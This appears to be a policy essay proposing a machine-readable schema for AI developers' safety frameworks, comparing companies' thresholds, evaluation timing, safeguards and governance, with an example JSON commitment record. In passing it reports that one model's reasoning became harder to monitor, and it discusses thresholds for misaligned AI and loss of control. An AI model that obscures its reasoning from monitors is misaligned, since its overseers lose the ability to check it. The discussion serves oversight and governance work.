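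Her first example comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal during a capability test could mean that the model can't do the task or that it won't. OpenAI counts refusals as successes. This choice can greatly affect the score. Suppose the imaginary Model A, which completed 9 of 40 cyberattack tasks, refused 11 of the others and failed the remaining 20.

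| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 9 out of 40 | 22.5% |
| Leave out | 9 out of 29 | 31% |
| Count as successes | 20 out of 40 | 50% |

If a framework set its threshold at 40%, only OpenAI's method would put Model A over it. That method is the cautious one because it risks overstating what a model can do. A company whose framework gives the threshold but not the scoring rule can pick the rule after seeing the results.

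The other examples are harder to record in a single field. The same system card reports that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment (roughly, how far its aims match what its developer intends) as the main safeguard. It also stated that it would accept no further loss of monitorability. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute before release, and a few days later committed to embedding outside evaluators.

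Having a regulator own the list of decisions to be explained is a good idea, and a format for safety frameworks could borrow it. If developers wrote the list themselves, they could leave out the decisions they least wanted to explain. Some decisions would still be hard to capture. A menu of answers could cover the few ways to score a refusal, but there is no such menu for releasing a model that is harder to monitor, and a company could fill that field with a bland paragraph. Companies would also argue that some of the decisions on the list were purely technical.

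### How specific a framework should be

Fields for thresholds and deadlines are of little use if a framework doesn't define any, and people disagree about how far the law should require them. In their Carnegie report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect California's choice to shape how the state manages AI risk for years, though the report's summary doesn't recommend a level of detail. They write that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Under the report's "trust but verify" approach, companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. Companies would have to disclose some detail for this to work, because public bodies can't verify a statement like "We take appropriate precautions".

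Supporters of firm rules point to the companies' record. The advocacy group ARI argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, with no external standard to stop it. ARI wants binding federal rules, which go well beyond clearer wording. But its complaint depends on clear wording, because nobody can show that a company retreated from a promise that was never definite. Enforcement depends on it too. California's Attorney General would need little more than the dates of testing and first internal use to show that a company broke a promise to test before internal use, but would find it hard to show a breach if the company had said only that it "may consider" testing.

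On the other side, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track, and that compulsory transparency is the right place to start. Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* prefers guidance from NIST, which is usually voluntary and continually revised, though it is discussing safety standards in general, not the wording of frameworks. A company that names a particular cyberattack test in its framework, for example, may find a year later that every new model passes it, and must then either run a useless test or break its commitment.

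Companies also have a legal reason to be vague. SB 53 penalises a developer that breaks its own framework, so each definite promise creates a possible violation. The maximum penalty of $1 million is small, at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue. In Illinois the maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations, according to a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft. But California's penalty applies to each violation, and the law doesn't explain how to count them. A company whose record listed 60 numbered promises might reasonably fear that the state would count each one it broke as a separate violation.

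The argument from legal exposure seems stronger to me than the argument from new evidence.

SB 53 lets a company change its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes any material change with reasons, so the company can make a specific promise and revise it as the evidence changes. But a company that revises often may seem to be backing down, even when the new test is better than the old one.

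A format shouldn't require a number for every threshold, because some companies would invent one and others would ignore the format. It can instead show which parts of a promise are firm. Suppose Example Lab wrote: "Before anyone outside the testing team uses a new model, we will run the most demanding cyberattack test available to us, and publish which test we chose and why." The timing is fixed but the choice of test is open, so the lab can adopt a better test without amending its framework, and an auditor can still check whether the lab ran the test before wider use. A single label of "specific" or "vague" would misdescribe that promise, so the record needs separate fields for the timing, the method and the strength of the wording.

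## Finding the common content of existing frameworks

The second step is to compare the existing frameworks and find what they have in common, because a field that answers users' questions doesn't help if hardly any company can fill it. Designers can start from two published lists, one by METR and one by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers.

### Where the two lists agree

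METR sorts the contents of frameworks into nine elements, and in December 2025 it counted how many of the twelve companies include each one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, published in November 2024 when only a handful of companies had a framework, proposes five components: risk identification, thresholds, assessment, mitigation and governance. The last column below gives a suggested match between the two lists.

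| METR's element | Companies with it, out of 12 | Companies without it | Forum's component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA | Thresholds |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver | Mitigation |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None | Mitigation |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA | Mitigation |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI | Mitigation |
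| Full elicitation (tests that draw out everything a model can do) | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA | None; assessment is nearest |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA | Assessment |
| Accountability | 12 | None | Governance |
| Updates to the framework | 12 | None | Governance |

Under both lists, a company should set thresholds, test its models on some schedule, apply safeguards, stop if the safeguards fall short, and explain who is responsible and how the framework will change. The Forum makes risk identification a separate component, while METR treats threat models (the routes by which a model could cause harm) as background to the thresholds. The Forum also wants companies to explain why they chose their thresholds.

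This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the Forum's brief cites an earlier edition of METR's comparison and both organisations worked from the same few frameworks.

METR's finer divisions suit a machine-readable format better than the Forum's. The Forum puts four of METR's elements under mitigation, but a company can protect its models from theft without promising to halt development. By METR's count, six companies have conditions for halting both development and deployment, five have conditions for only one of them, and Cohere has conditions for neither. The Forum's table also lists defining thresholds under two components, so two people could file the same sentence under different components.

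Six of the twelve companies have frameworks with all nine elements, while NVIDIA's and Naver's have five each and Cohere's has four. Every framework includes deployment safeguards, accountability and updates, and a company could include all three without making any conditional commitment. A format that required a threshold would exclude three of the companies.

### The current terms of five developers

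METR's count is already out of date in places. It used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which included cyber operations and radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks it covered. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since 8 July, has no threshold for those. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

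Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026 and now has Tracked Capability Levels as well as the older Critical Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new levels trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical. OpenAI has two current documents, the Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) and the *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

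NVIDIA and Cohere take a different approach, which METR describes as emphasising domain-specific risks instead of only catastrophic ones. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope et al., 2025) explains that NVIDIA applied its existing risk framework because it was not developing frontier models.

The table below compares each developer's term with one of these plain definitions. Without a common reference, someone would have to compare every developer's terms with every other's.

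| Item | Meaning that counts as an exact match |
|---|---|
| Threshold | A level of capability that calls for further action |
| Risk domains | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and cyberattacks, the two domains in the Forum's brief |
| Evaluation timing | A named point or interval for testing models |
| Safeguards | Protections that a threshold calls for |
| Decision-maker | The role that decides whether a model goes ahead |

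"Close" means the developer's term covers part of the definition or something closely related to it. Extra content, such as a third risk domain, doesn't count against a match.

| Developer | Threshold | Risk domains | Evaluation timing | Safeguards | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, v3.4, July 2026 | Close: "capability or usage threshold" | Close: chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Close: Risk Reports every 3–6 months, plus extra analyses of some models | Exact: "mitigations" | Exact: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
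| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | Exact: "High" and "Critical", or "Tiers" | Exact: CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Exact: before deployment | Exact: "safeguards" or "mitigations" | Close: Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind, v3.1, April 2026 | Exact: "Critical" and "Tracked Capability Levels" | Exact: CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, machine learning research, misalignment | Close: throughout a model's life | Exact: "mitigations" | Close: AGI Safety Council |
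| NVIDIA, August 2025 | Absent | Exact: CBRN, cyber offence, persuasion, discrimination at scale | Absent | Close: "risk-mitigation measures" | Close: oversight, but no executive risk officer |
| Cohere, as of December 2025 | Absent | Close: malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination, insecure code | Absent | Close: security and deployment measures | Close: a role resembling a risk officer |

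Some entries rely on earlier versions of the frameworks or on other people's readings of them. Google DeepMind's risk domains are those METR listed for version 3.0. Its council entry comes from *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), which is based on version 2.0. The entries for Cohere, and most of those for NVIDIA, come from METR and Stelling and colleagues. Anyone making an official mapping should ask the developers to confirm their own rows.

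Ten of the 25 matches are exact, eleven are close and four are absent. A "close" mark is of little use without a note on the difference. Cohere's risk domains are marked close only because malware is a tool for cyberattacks. Anthropic's timing is marked close because the intervals apply to reports about its models, not to the tests themselves. Anthropic also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, not when employees start using the model.

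OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the governance framework does not specify who acts on them. It states that a model "may be approved" if the remaining risk is acceptable, and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail. Mapping each document separately would therefore give a different answer from mapping all of a company's documents together.

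The same two documents contain an exact match that no word search would find. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI defines Tier 2 in almost the same words as "High" in the Preparedness Framework, and Tier 3 in the same words as "Critical". Tier 1 has no counterpart.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

METR's count gives a passing mention the same weight as a detailed procedure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 study in which Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve companies, better shows how much each framework contains. They adapted their 65 criteria from a proposal by Campos and colleagues (2025), which borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a percentage on each criterion and supported it with quotations from the company's framework. The criteria are weighted, so some can count more toward the total.

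| Dimension | What the criteria look for | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Classifying known risks, searching for unknown ones, working out how they lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Stating how much risk is acceptable and turning that into measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Specifying safeguards in advance and checking that they work | 21% | 54% |
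| Risk governance | Saying who decides, who checks and what outsiders can see | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion. For example, suppose one company scores 80% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scores 20% and 50%. Their averages are 45% and 35%, but the peer ceiling is 65%, the average of 80% and 50%.

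Taking the highest of the twelve companies' scores on each criterion gives a ceiling of 54%, triple the median, which suggests that companies could improve a lot by borrowing from one another. This figure is probably slightly too high, because scoring involves judgement, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and picking the highest scores tends to select the graders' most generous ones. Nobody has shown that one company could carry out all those practices together, either. But the ceiling is useful to designers because every practice that contributes to it is already in some company's framework, so a format needs a place for it.

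The low scores show which fields would be mostly empty. Nearly every company scored close to zero on finding risks it hadn't already listed, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate. Seven scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail.

Campos and colleagues also propose a stricter form of conditional commitment than most frameworks contain. When a measure of danger reaches a set level, a measure of protection must reach a set level too. An invented example would be: "If a model completes 40% of our cyberattack tasks, our filter must block 99% of test requests for working exploits." Such a promise would be easy to put into fields, whereas a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards doesn't specify the required level of protection.

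In 2024 Alaga and colleagues had proposed a much coarser rubric, with seven criteria each graded from A to F, but didn't apply it to any company. Grading twelve companies with it would have taken 84 grades instead of 780 scores. But a criterion such as "robustness" is too broad for a company to know which practices would earn an A, or for a second grader to know which passage to check. Stelling and colleagues expect a framework that does well on their 65 criteria to do well on the broader rubrics too, which is plausible but untested.

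The 65 criteria are a better source of candidate fields for a format than the seven grades, because each criterion points to something a reader can look up. The grades are closer to conclusions someone might reach after reading the whole record. The scores don't belong in a developer's record, since they are an outsider's opinion of one version.

### What risk-management standards define and frameworks leave out

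Other industries agreed on terms for managing risk long ago, and borrowing them would be convenient. Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), including its general guidance on risk and its standard for medical devices.

The biggest gap is the definition of risk. The medical device standard defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The frameworks mostly leave the term undefined and set thresholds by what a model can do, without connecting them to how likely or how severe the harm would be. Aviation connects severity to likelihood by requiring that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. No framework in the comparison sets a similar limit for cyberattacks.

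Unless frameworks state likelihood and severity, readers can't tell whether two thresholds represent the same amount of risk. Ziosi and colleagues find this unclear even within a single company's framework. A "High" rating for biology may represent a different amount of risk from a "High" rating for cyber offence.

Definitions in the standards also vary. ISO's general guidance defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which could include missing a sales target. The standards and AI developers also use some of the same words for different things. In ISO's vocabulary, "risk evaluation" means comparing a risk with the company's criteria to decide whether to accept it. AI developers use "evaluation" for the earlier test, so a field called `evaluation` would contain both test dates and decisions about risk.

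The standards are more helpful on responsibility, because they separate the managers who must deal with a risk from the people who oversee them. Anthropic's policy fits that distinction fairly well. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do with the model, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must also approve the report. A format with only a single "decision-maker" field could not record that condition.

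Frameworks have useful features that the standards lack, such as a quick test that triggers a more thorough one, or fuller rules for reporting incidents. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while a developer may revise its framework several times in a single year. Designers should borrow definitions where the meanings agree, but a compulsory field for the probability of harm would mostly produce blanks or guesses.

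### Content that resists a common field

When commitments in different frameworks are hard to match, it is usually because different conditions trigger them. Suppose a model lets someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a known biological weapon. Four companies would probably classify the model as follows.

| Developer | Label | Detail that the label hides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production" | The help must be significant, and the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage |
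| OpenAI | "High", or "Tier 2" | The help must go beyond what the tools of 2021 offered |
| Microsoft | "High" | The same help to a low-skilled person could be "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind, v3.0 | "CBRN uplift level 1", one of its "Critical" levels | The model must add expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI |

A search for "critical" would find this ability in Google DeepMind's record but miss it in OpenAI's and Microsoft's. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in biology only if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. A shared value such as `critical` would be worse than no field at all, because users would assume it meant the same thing in every record.

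Two companies could run the same test, get the same score and correctly reach opposite conclusions about their own thresholds if they compare their models with different baselines. METR quotes Meta's rule that a threshold depends on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta's new model may not count if a rival has already released one that does the same thing. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares the model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023, so a rival's release this year makes no difference.

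Frameworks may also require different amounts of proof before safeguards apply. Amazon applies safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI has sometimes acted on less proof. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. An inconclusive test would lead to safeguards under OpenAI's approach but not under the wording of Amazon's rule. Recording both as "triggered by capability tests" would hide this difference.

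Some thresholds depend on factors outside the model. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI takes account of how much people rely on a system and what it has access to, so a model could cross it when employees give it new permissions, even if its abilities haven't changed. One test in the threshold for automated research is whether AI progress is running at double its earlier pace, probably because of AI's own contribution. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if one year used to bring a ninefold gain, the company would look for roughly an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). But it must also estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can measure directly. A machine-readable format could easily record the numbers in fields, but not the judgement about what caused the speed-up. Anthropic revised the automated research threshold in April and again in July, and admits that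 it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Companies also use the term "catastrophic risk" with different meanings. OpenAI's governance framework uses the scale of harm in California's law. Anthropic's main policy uses the term in its plain sense, with existential threats as one example, and a separate document covers the legal definition.

A record also has to separate what a company promises from what it recommends. Anthropic's policy has one column for the company's own plans and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Copying a sentence from the wrong column would therefore record a recommendation as a promise. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap adds goals that the company will grade itself on but does not consider "hard commitments".

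Promises to stop development are the hardest to compare. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Under the current one, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations: when it has clear evidence that it leads its competitors on highly capable models, and when it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it doesn't yet match. It may still pause in other cases, but doesn't promise to. A yes-or-no field for whether a company has conditions for halting development would contain "yes" for both versions.

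## Designing the schema

The schema below splits a promise into who acts, on what condition, by when, and with what exceptions. A record has to separate these parts to show how much less Anthropic now promises about halting development. The schema is a made-up example, and no developer, regulator or standards body uses it.

### An illustrative schema

The schema has eight types of record.

| Record type | What it holds | What it links to |
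|---|---|---|
| Document version | Developer, title, version number, dates of publication and effect | The version before it |
| Risk domain | The developer's name for a kind of risk, and its definition | Document version |
| Threshold | The developer's label, and the capability or risk level it stands for | Risk domain |
| Evaluation | A test the developer describes, and its timing | Thresholds it informs |
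| Safeguard | A protection, and how strong it must be | Thresholds that call for it |
| Responsible role | A post or committee, and whether it decides, advises or receives reports | Document version |
| Conditional commitment | One promise, in the fields below | Any of the above |
| Change | What differs between two versions, and the developer's stated reason | The old and new records |

Every record also has an identifier, the passage it comes from, and a note of whether the developer or an outsider made the record. Evaluation records cover planned tests, not results.

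The links save repetition and reveal changes that a reader could miss. Suppose three of Example Lab's promises depend on one cyberattack threshold. If the lab raises the threshold, all three promises become weaker, though their wording stays the same. Because each promise links to the threshold's record, software can list the affected promises.

The commitment record is the core of the schema. Take this promise from Example Lab:

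> If a model reaches Cyber Level 2, the Safety Committee will apply appropriate safeguards before anyone outside the testing team uses it, unless the chief executive approves limited research use.

| Field | What it holds | Entry for this promise |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The role that must act | Safety Committee |
| Trigger | The condition, and how much proof it takes | Cyber Level 2; no standard of proof |
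| Action | What the actor does, and the standard it must meet | Apply safeguards that are "appropriate" |
| Deadline | A date, or an event that the action must precede or follow | Before internal use |
| Strength | `will`, `intends_to` or `may` | `will` |
| Exceptions | Who can waive the promise, for what, and for how long | Chief executive, for limited research use; no time limit |
| Source passage | The exact words and where they appear | The full sentence, section 3.2 |

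In JSON, the record looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "commitment",
  "id": "EL-C-014",
  "document_version": "EL-2.0",
  "encoded_by": "developer",
  "actor": "safety_committee",
  "trigger": { "threshold": "cyber_level_2", "proof": "not_stated" },
  "action": {
    "type": "apply_safeguards",
    "standard": "appropriate",
    "precision": "left_open"
  },
  "deadline": "before_internal_use",
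  "strength": "will",
  "exceptions": [
    {
      "approver": "chief_executive",
      "scope": "limited research use",
      "time_limit": "not_stated"
    }
  ],
  "source_passage": {
    "section": "3.2",
    "text": "If a model reaches Cyber Level 2, the Safety Committee will apply appropriate safeguards before anyone outside the testing team uses it, unless the chief executive approves limited research use."
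  }
}
```

The schema has a `proof` slot because companies such as Amazon and OpenAI differ in how much proof they need before they act. A promise that always applies, such as a promise to do a yearly review, would have `always` as its trigger.

The verb determines the value of the strength field. "Must" and "commit to" count as `will`, "plan to" and "aim to" count as `intends_to`, and "can" counts as `may`. A developer that writes "we will consider additional safeguards" uses a firm verb but promises only to think about them. The list of actions therefore needs its own entry for `consider`, or the record would show a firm promise to add safeguards.

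An exception can be pages away from the commitment it limits. If a framework's last section lets the chief executive override any requirement, every commitment record has to link to that section. Otherwise each commitment will look unconditional to anyone who finds it through a search.

### Borrowing from security controls, strategic plans and agent rules

Designers can build on existing formats for security requirements, organisations' plans and rules for AI agents.

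The security format is the NIST-led Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). A control is a security requirement, such as reviewing a policy at set intervals. NIST's *Layers and Models* explains how the files build on one another. An authority publishes a catalog of controls, and an organisation selects and adjusts some of them in a profile. The owner of a computer system writes a plan for meeting the profile, and assessors then record what they intend to check, what they found and what still needs fixing. Each file imports the one it depends on, so software can trace a finding back to the original control. A format for safety frameworks could link a promise to a test report and an auditor's finding in the same way.

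OSCAL also has a good way of handling requirements that leave a detail open. NIST's *Annotated Example* encodes a control that requires organisations to review their access policy at an "organization-defined frequency". The OSCAL version keeps the sentence, gives it an identifier, and puts a named slot where the frequency should go. A program can then list every unfilled slot. "Appropriate safeguards" has a similar gap, which the `standard` entry in Example Lab's record marks. But an organisation that adopts NIST's control has to choose a frequency, whereas Example Lab doesn't have to define "appropriate".

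OSCAL is a poor fit in other respects. It suits rules that one authority writes and many organisations follow, whereas each AI developer writes rules that only it follows. A regulator could get around this by turning California's ten topics into a catalog and treating each company's framework as its plan for meeting them. However, an OSCAL plan describes a particular system, and a framework covers models that don't exist yet. OSCAL catalogs also have no place for introductory prose, according to NIST's *OSCAL Control Layer*, so a developer's explanation of why it chose its thresholds could be lost.

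The designers could add what is missing, since OSCAL lets publishers define extra properties. NIST says that a catalog can hold controls from any control-based framework, and *Continuous Proactive Security with OSCAL* (Iorga, 2025) likens the format to Esperanto. But if designers added a property called `strength`, other people's software couldn't interpret it until everyone agreed on a definition. Reaching that agreement is the hard part, and OSCAL wouldn't make it easier.

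Using OSCAL would also add considerable complexity. Knight's *Create Schemas for Each Layer in the Logical Model* recounts that some users reported problems with generating and reading OSCAL files automatically at scale. A group writing security controls for cloud computing responded by drafting them in a simpler schema and converting them to OSCAL on release, and another open-source project soon did the same. Designers of a framework format could also take this approach to serve auditors who already use OSCAL. NIST's *Open Security Controls Assessment Language* claims that the format can cut audits from months to minutes, but gives no measurements. The claim is most believable for checks that a program can make directly, such as inspecting a computer's settings, but no program can check whether a safeguard was appropriate.

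StratML, or Strategy Markup Language, encodes organisations' plans. ISO's *Document management — Strategy markup language (StratML) — Part 1* (2015) defines elements for an organisation's mission, vision, values, goals, objectives and stakeholders, along with identifiers and dates. It records the submitter separately, which is useful when an outsider encodes the plan. One aim listed on StratML's website is to link goals and objectives to the other records an organisation produces in its ordinary work. A safety framework needs similar links to its test reports.

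By December 2025 the StratML collection held 6,828 documents, according to Ambur (2025), who promotes the standard. This is decent evidence that plans from very different organisations can fit into a small set of elements, though it doesn't show that anyone uses the documents. The elements are too loose for safety promises. Example Lab could enter "Apply appropriate safeguards to models at Cyber Level 2" as an objective, but the core standard has no separate fields for the trigger, the exceptions or the difference between "will" and "may". A second part of StratML adds performance indicators, which would help measure progress towards a goal, but a conditional commitment may require nothing for years and then a great deal in a week.

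Policy Cards come closest to the form of a conditional commitment. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a JSON file that accompanies an AI agent and sets out what it may do. Each rule has a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect, which is always `allow`, `deny` or `require_escalation`. In a banking example, the agent can pay up to £2,000 to a known payee if the customer has passed identity checks and the risk score is below 0.70. If the score is 0.70 or above, the agent must ask a supervisor. If the payee is on a sanctions list, the agent must refuse.

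The exceptions are well designed because each has a named approver, a justification and a fixed expiry period. For example, the card for a medical triage assistant lets a remote clinic override a rule for 12 hours if two people approve. Example Lab's promise has a named approver but no time limit, and the `time_limit` entry in its record makes this easy to see.

Policy Cards assume that software can evaluate every condition at the moment the agent acts. Software can check a payment's amount and risk score, but it can't determine whether a model "could give a novice meaningful help" with a weapon, which a developer may need weeks of testing and argument to decide. The rules also apply to a software agent, so they don't need `intends_to`, whereas a safety framework contains promises about what people in a company will do. Mavračić's example cards for banking, medicine and defence show that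 the schema can hold such rules, but the paper doesn't measure whether agents obey them.

### Fixed fields or free text

A fixed list of values lets readers filter and count, while free text lets a developer describe an unusual promise that the designers didn't foresee without forcing it into the nearest category. The ten questions from the five user groups help decide which to use for each field. Readers need to filter by risk, action, deadline and strength, so those fields should have fixed values. Nobody needs to sort frameworks by the full description of a threshold, so it can stay as text under a label, which NIST's draft templates for AI documentation also allow.

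Existing formats differ in how strictly they enforce their lists of values or fields. lmodel's *Enum*, an independent rendering of part of OSCAL, lists five values for how far an organisation has carried out a control, including `partial` and `planned`, but permits any other value. The Policy Cards validator, by contrast, rejects a card with any field that the schema doesn't define.

The schema should reject unknown field names. If a clerk typed `exeptions` and the validator accepted it, software looking for `exceptions` would find nothing, and the promise would look unconditional. The schema should be more flexible about values, so that a developer whose action isn't on the list can enter `other` and describe it, as Hugging Face allows for licences. If many developers describe the same action under `other`, the designers will know to add it to the list.

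The number of fields also matters. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments keep databases of frontier models, and advises requiring only the information a registry needs for its purpose, most of which developers should already have. The seven commitment fields meet that standard because they only rearrange what a framework already contains, but a compulsory field for the probability of harm would not.

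Even seven fields are too many for people to type as JSON. In *The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL)*, Piez (2019), who helped design the language, argues that security experts shouldn't also have to become experts in encoding text, and that a good format should be hidden behind a sensible interface. People who write safety frameworks would need an ordinary web form that shows the source sentence beside the questions.

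### One vocabulary or many

Requiring every developer to use the same terms would make frameworks easy to compare, but the comparisons would often be wrong. For example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use "Critical" for different levels of danger. If each developer kept its own terms, its record would be accurate, but readers would have to work out how the terms compare.

The best compromise is to keep the developer's own label in each record and link it to a shared term in a separate mapping file, like the table of legal clauses. Twelve developers would need only twelve mappings to a shared list, compared with 66 (12 × 11 ÷ 2) if each were mapped to every other.

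OSCAL's terms for these relationships are more informative than "exact" and "close". The terms, taken from set theory, include `equivalent-to`, `subset-of`, `superset-of`, `intersects-with` and `no-relationship`. OpenAI's Tier 2 for biological and chemical threats is `equivalent-to` its older "High". A risk domain limited to chemical and biological weapons is a `subset-of` the usual domain, which also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons probably `intersects-with` OpenAI's "High", because a model could meet both definitions or only one.

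If Lab A's term is a subset of the shared term, and the shared term is a subset of Lab B's, then Lab A's term is a subset of Lab B's. But if both labs' terms are subsets of the shared term, they may have nothing in common, as when Lab A covers only biological weapons and Lab B only nuclear ones. Software could therefore use the mappings to find every company that addresses some part of the shared domain, but not to conclude that two companies address the same part.

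### Four reasons for an empty field

A single blank would be simple, but it could mean several things, each of which calls for a different response from the reader.

| Value | Meaning | What a reader might do next |
|---|---|---|
| `not_stated` | The encoder looked, and the framework doesn't address it | Ask the developer to address it |
| `redacted` | The developer removed it and gave a ground | Ask a regulator to check the full text |
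| `not_applicable` | The question doesn't arise for this promise | Nothing |
| `not_checked` | Nobody has looked yet | Read the framework |

The `not_checked` value is mainly for people outside the company, who may encode a framework's thresholds one month and its governance the next. Without it, a half-finished record would make the company look negligent.

Designers should also stop people from typing placeholders into fields meant for data. In StratML's *2024 Performance Report*, the stakeholder for one goal is "[To be named]", and a program that counted stakeholders would count that as a stakeholder.

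The argument against separate `not_stated` and `not_applicable` values is that they give people more to disagree about, and a developer could choose `not_applicable` to avoid admitting that its framework omits something. For example, a company without a cyberattack threshold might claim that such thresholds don't apply to it. Requiring a short reason with every `not_applicable` wouldn't prevent this, but readers could at least judge the reason.

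### Identifiers that survive a revision

Researchers who want to know which promises a company has weakened must first match each promise in the new version of its framework with its predecessor. Section numbers are unreliable for this because they change whenever someone inserts a section. If each promise has a permanent identifier, researchers can match it even after it moves.

NIST's *Identifier Use and UUIDs* describes two kinds of identifier. People can read and remember one such as `EL-C-014`, but two organisations might choose the same one. A UUID (universally unique identifier) is a 128-bit number that software generates. No central body has to assign UUIDs, and two random ones are very unlikely to be the same. They would also keep the hazard numbers that Sidhpurwala and colleagues proposed from overlapping. A full record should have both kinds of identifier, although the example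 above shows only the readable one.

The harder question is when a promise has changed enough to need a new identifier. NIST's rule is to keep the identifier unless it would no longer refer to the same thing. A workable version for promises would keep it as long as the promise concerns the same action and the same risk. If Example Lab changed "will apply" to "may apply", the promise would keep its identifier, and software could show that its strength had dropped. With a new identifier, the same edit would look like one promise removed and an unrelated one added.

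When a developer splits a promise in two or merges several, the new promises need new identifiers, and the change record should link them to the old ones. A developer could still abuse this rule by giving a weakened promise a new identifier and leaving out the link. Readers would then see a removal and an addition in the same version, which should make them suspicious.

The change record should describe each edit neutrally, as `added`, `removed`, `reworded`, `split` or `merged`. Readers should judge for themselves whether a rewording weakens a commitment, and a developer is unlikely to label its own edit `weakened`. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or update their registry entries twice a year. If each commitment had a review date, as well as the framework as a whole, readers could tell a commitment the company has reviewed and decided to keep from one that has been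 forgotten.

### Whether the prose or the record prevails

A record will eventually conflict with its framework, so the format needs a rule for handling conflicts. Each possible rule has some merit.

Mavračić treats the Policy Card as "the authoritative specification" of the rules. That makes sense for an agent, because the software follows the card and may never be given the policy document a lawyer wrote. Making the machine-readable record authoritative would have some advantages for safety frameworks too, because developers would take great care over a record that bound them, and readers could trust its fields.

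The case for letting the prose prevail is stronger, though. Executives approve the prose and employees follow it. It contains reasons and qualifications that the record's fields can't hold, and it is what companies currently publish to comply with California's law. If the record prevailed, an employee who picked the wrong value from a menu could accidentally change the company's obligations. And a record made by an outsider can't override the developer's own document.

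A developer could keep everything in one file and generate the readable document from it, which would prevent the document and the data from diverging when someone edits only one. NIST points out that software can reproduce a control's original text from its OSCAL version. A sentence could still contradict its own fields if the file had "may apply" in `source_passage` and `will` in `strength`.

So the prose should prevail, but that rule alone would let a company publish a flattering record and fall back on the document whenever someone held it to the record. The developer should also have to correct any conflict by a fixed deadline and leave the correction visible. Where the prose is ambiguous, the developer's own record should count as its stated interpretation. If a framework commits the developer to tests "before deployment" and the developer's record has `before_internal_use`, the record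 is consistent with the prose and settles what the developer meant by "deployment". The company shouldn't be able to claim later that it meant public release.

Some companies will dislike that second addition and enter `not_stated` wherever their prose is ambiguous. Readers would still learn that the company was asked which meaning it intended and declined to choose.

### What validation can detect

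NIST's *Well-formed Data Formats and Valid OSCAL* distinguishes valid files from files that are only well-formed, which means they follow the syntax of their format, such as JSON. Policy Cards add checks on how fields relate. For example, a card can't expire before it takes effect, and an organisation must keep its logs for at least the interval between reviews so that reviewers can examine them.

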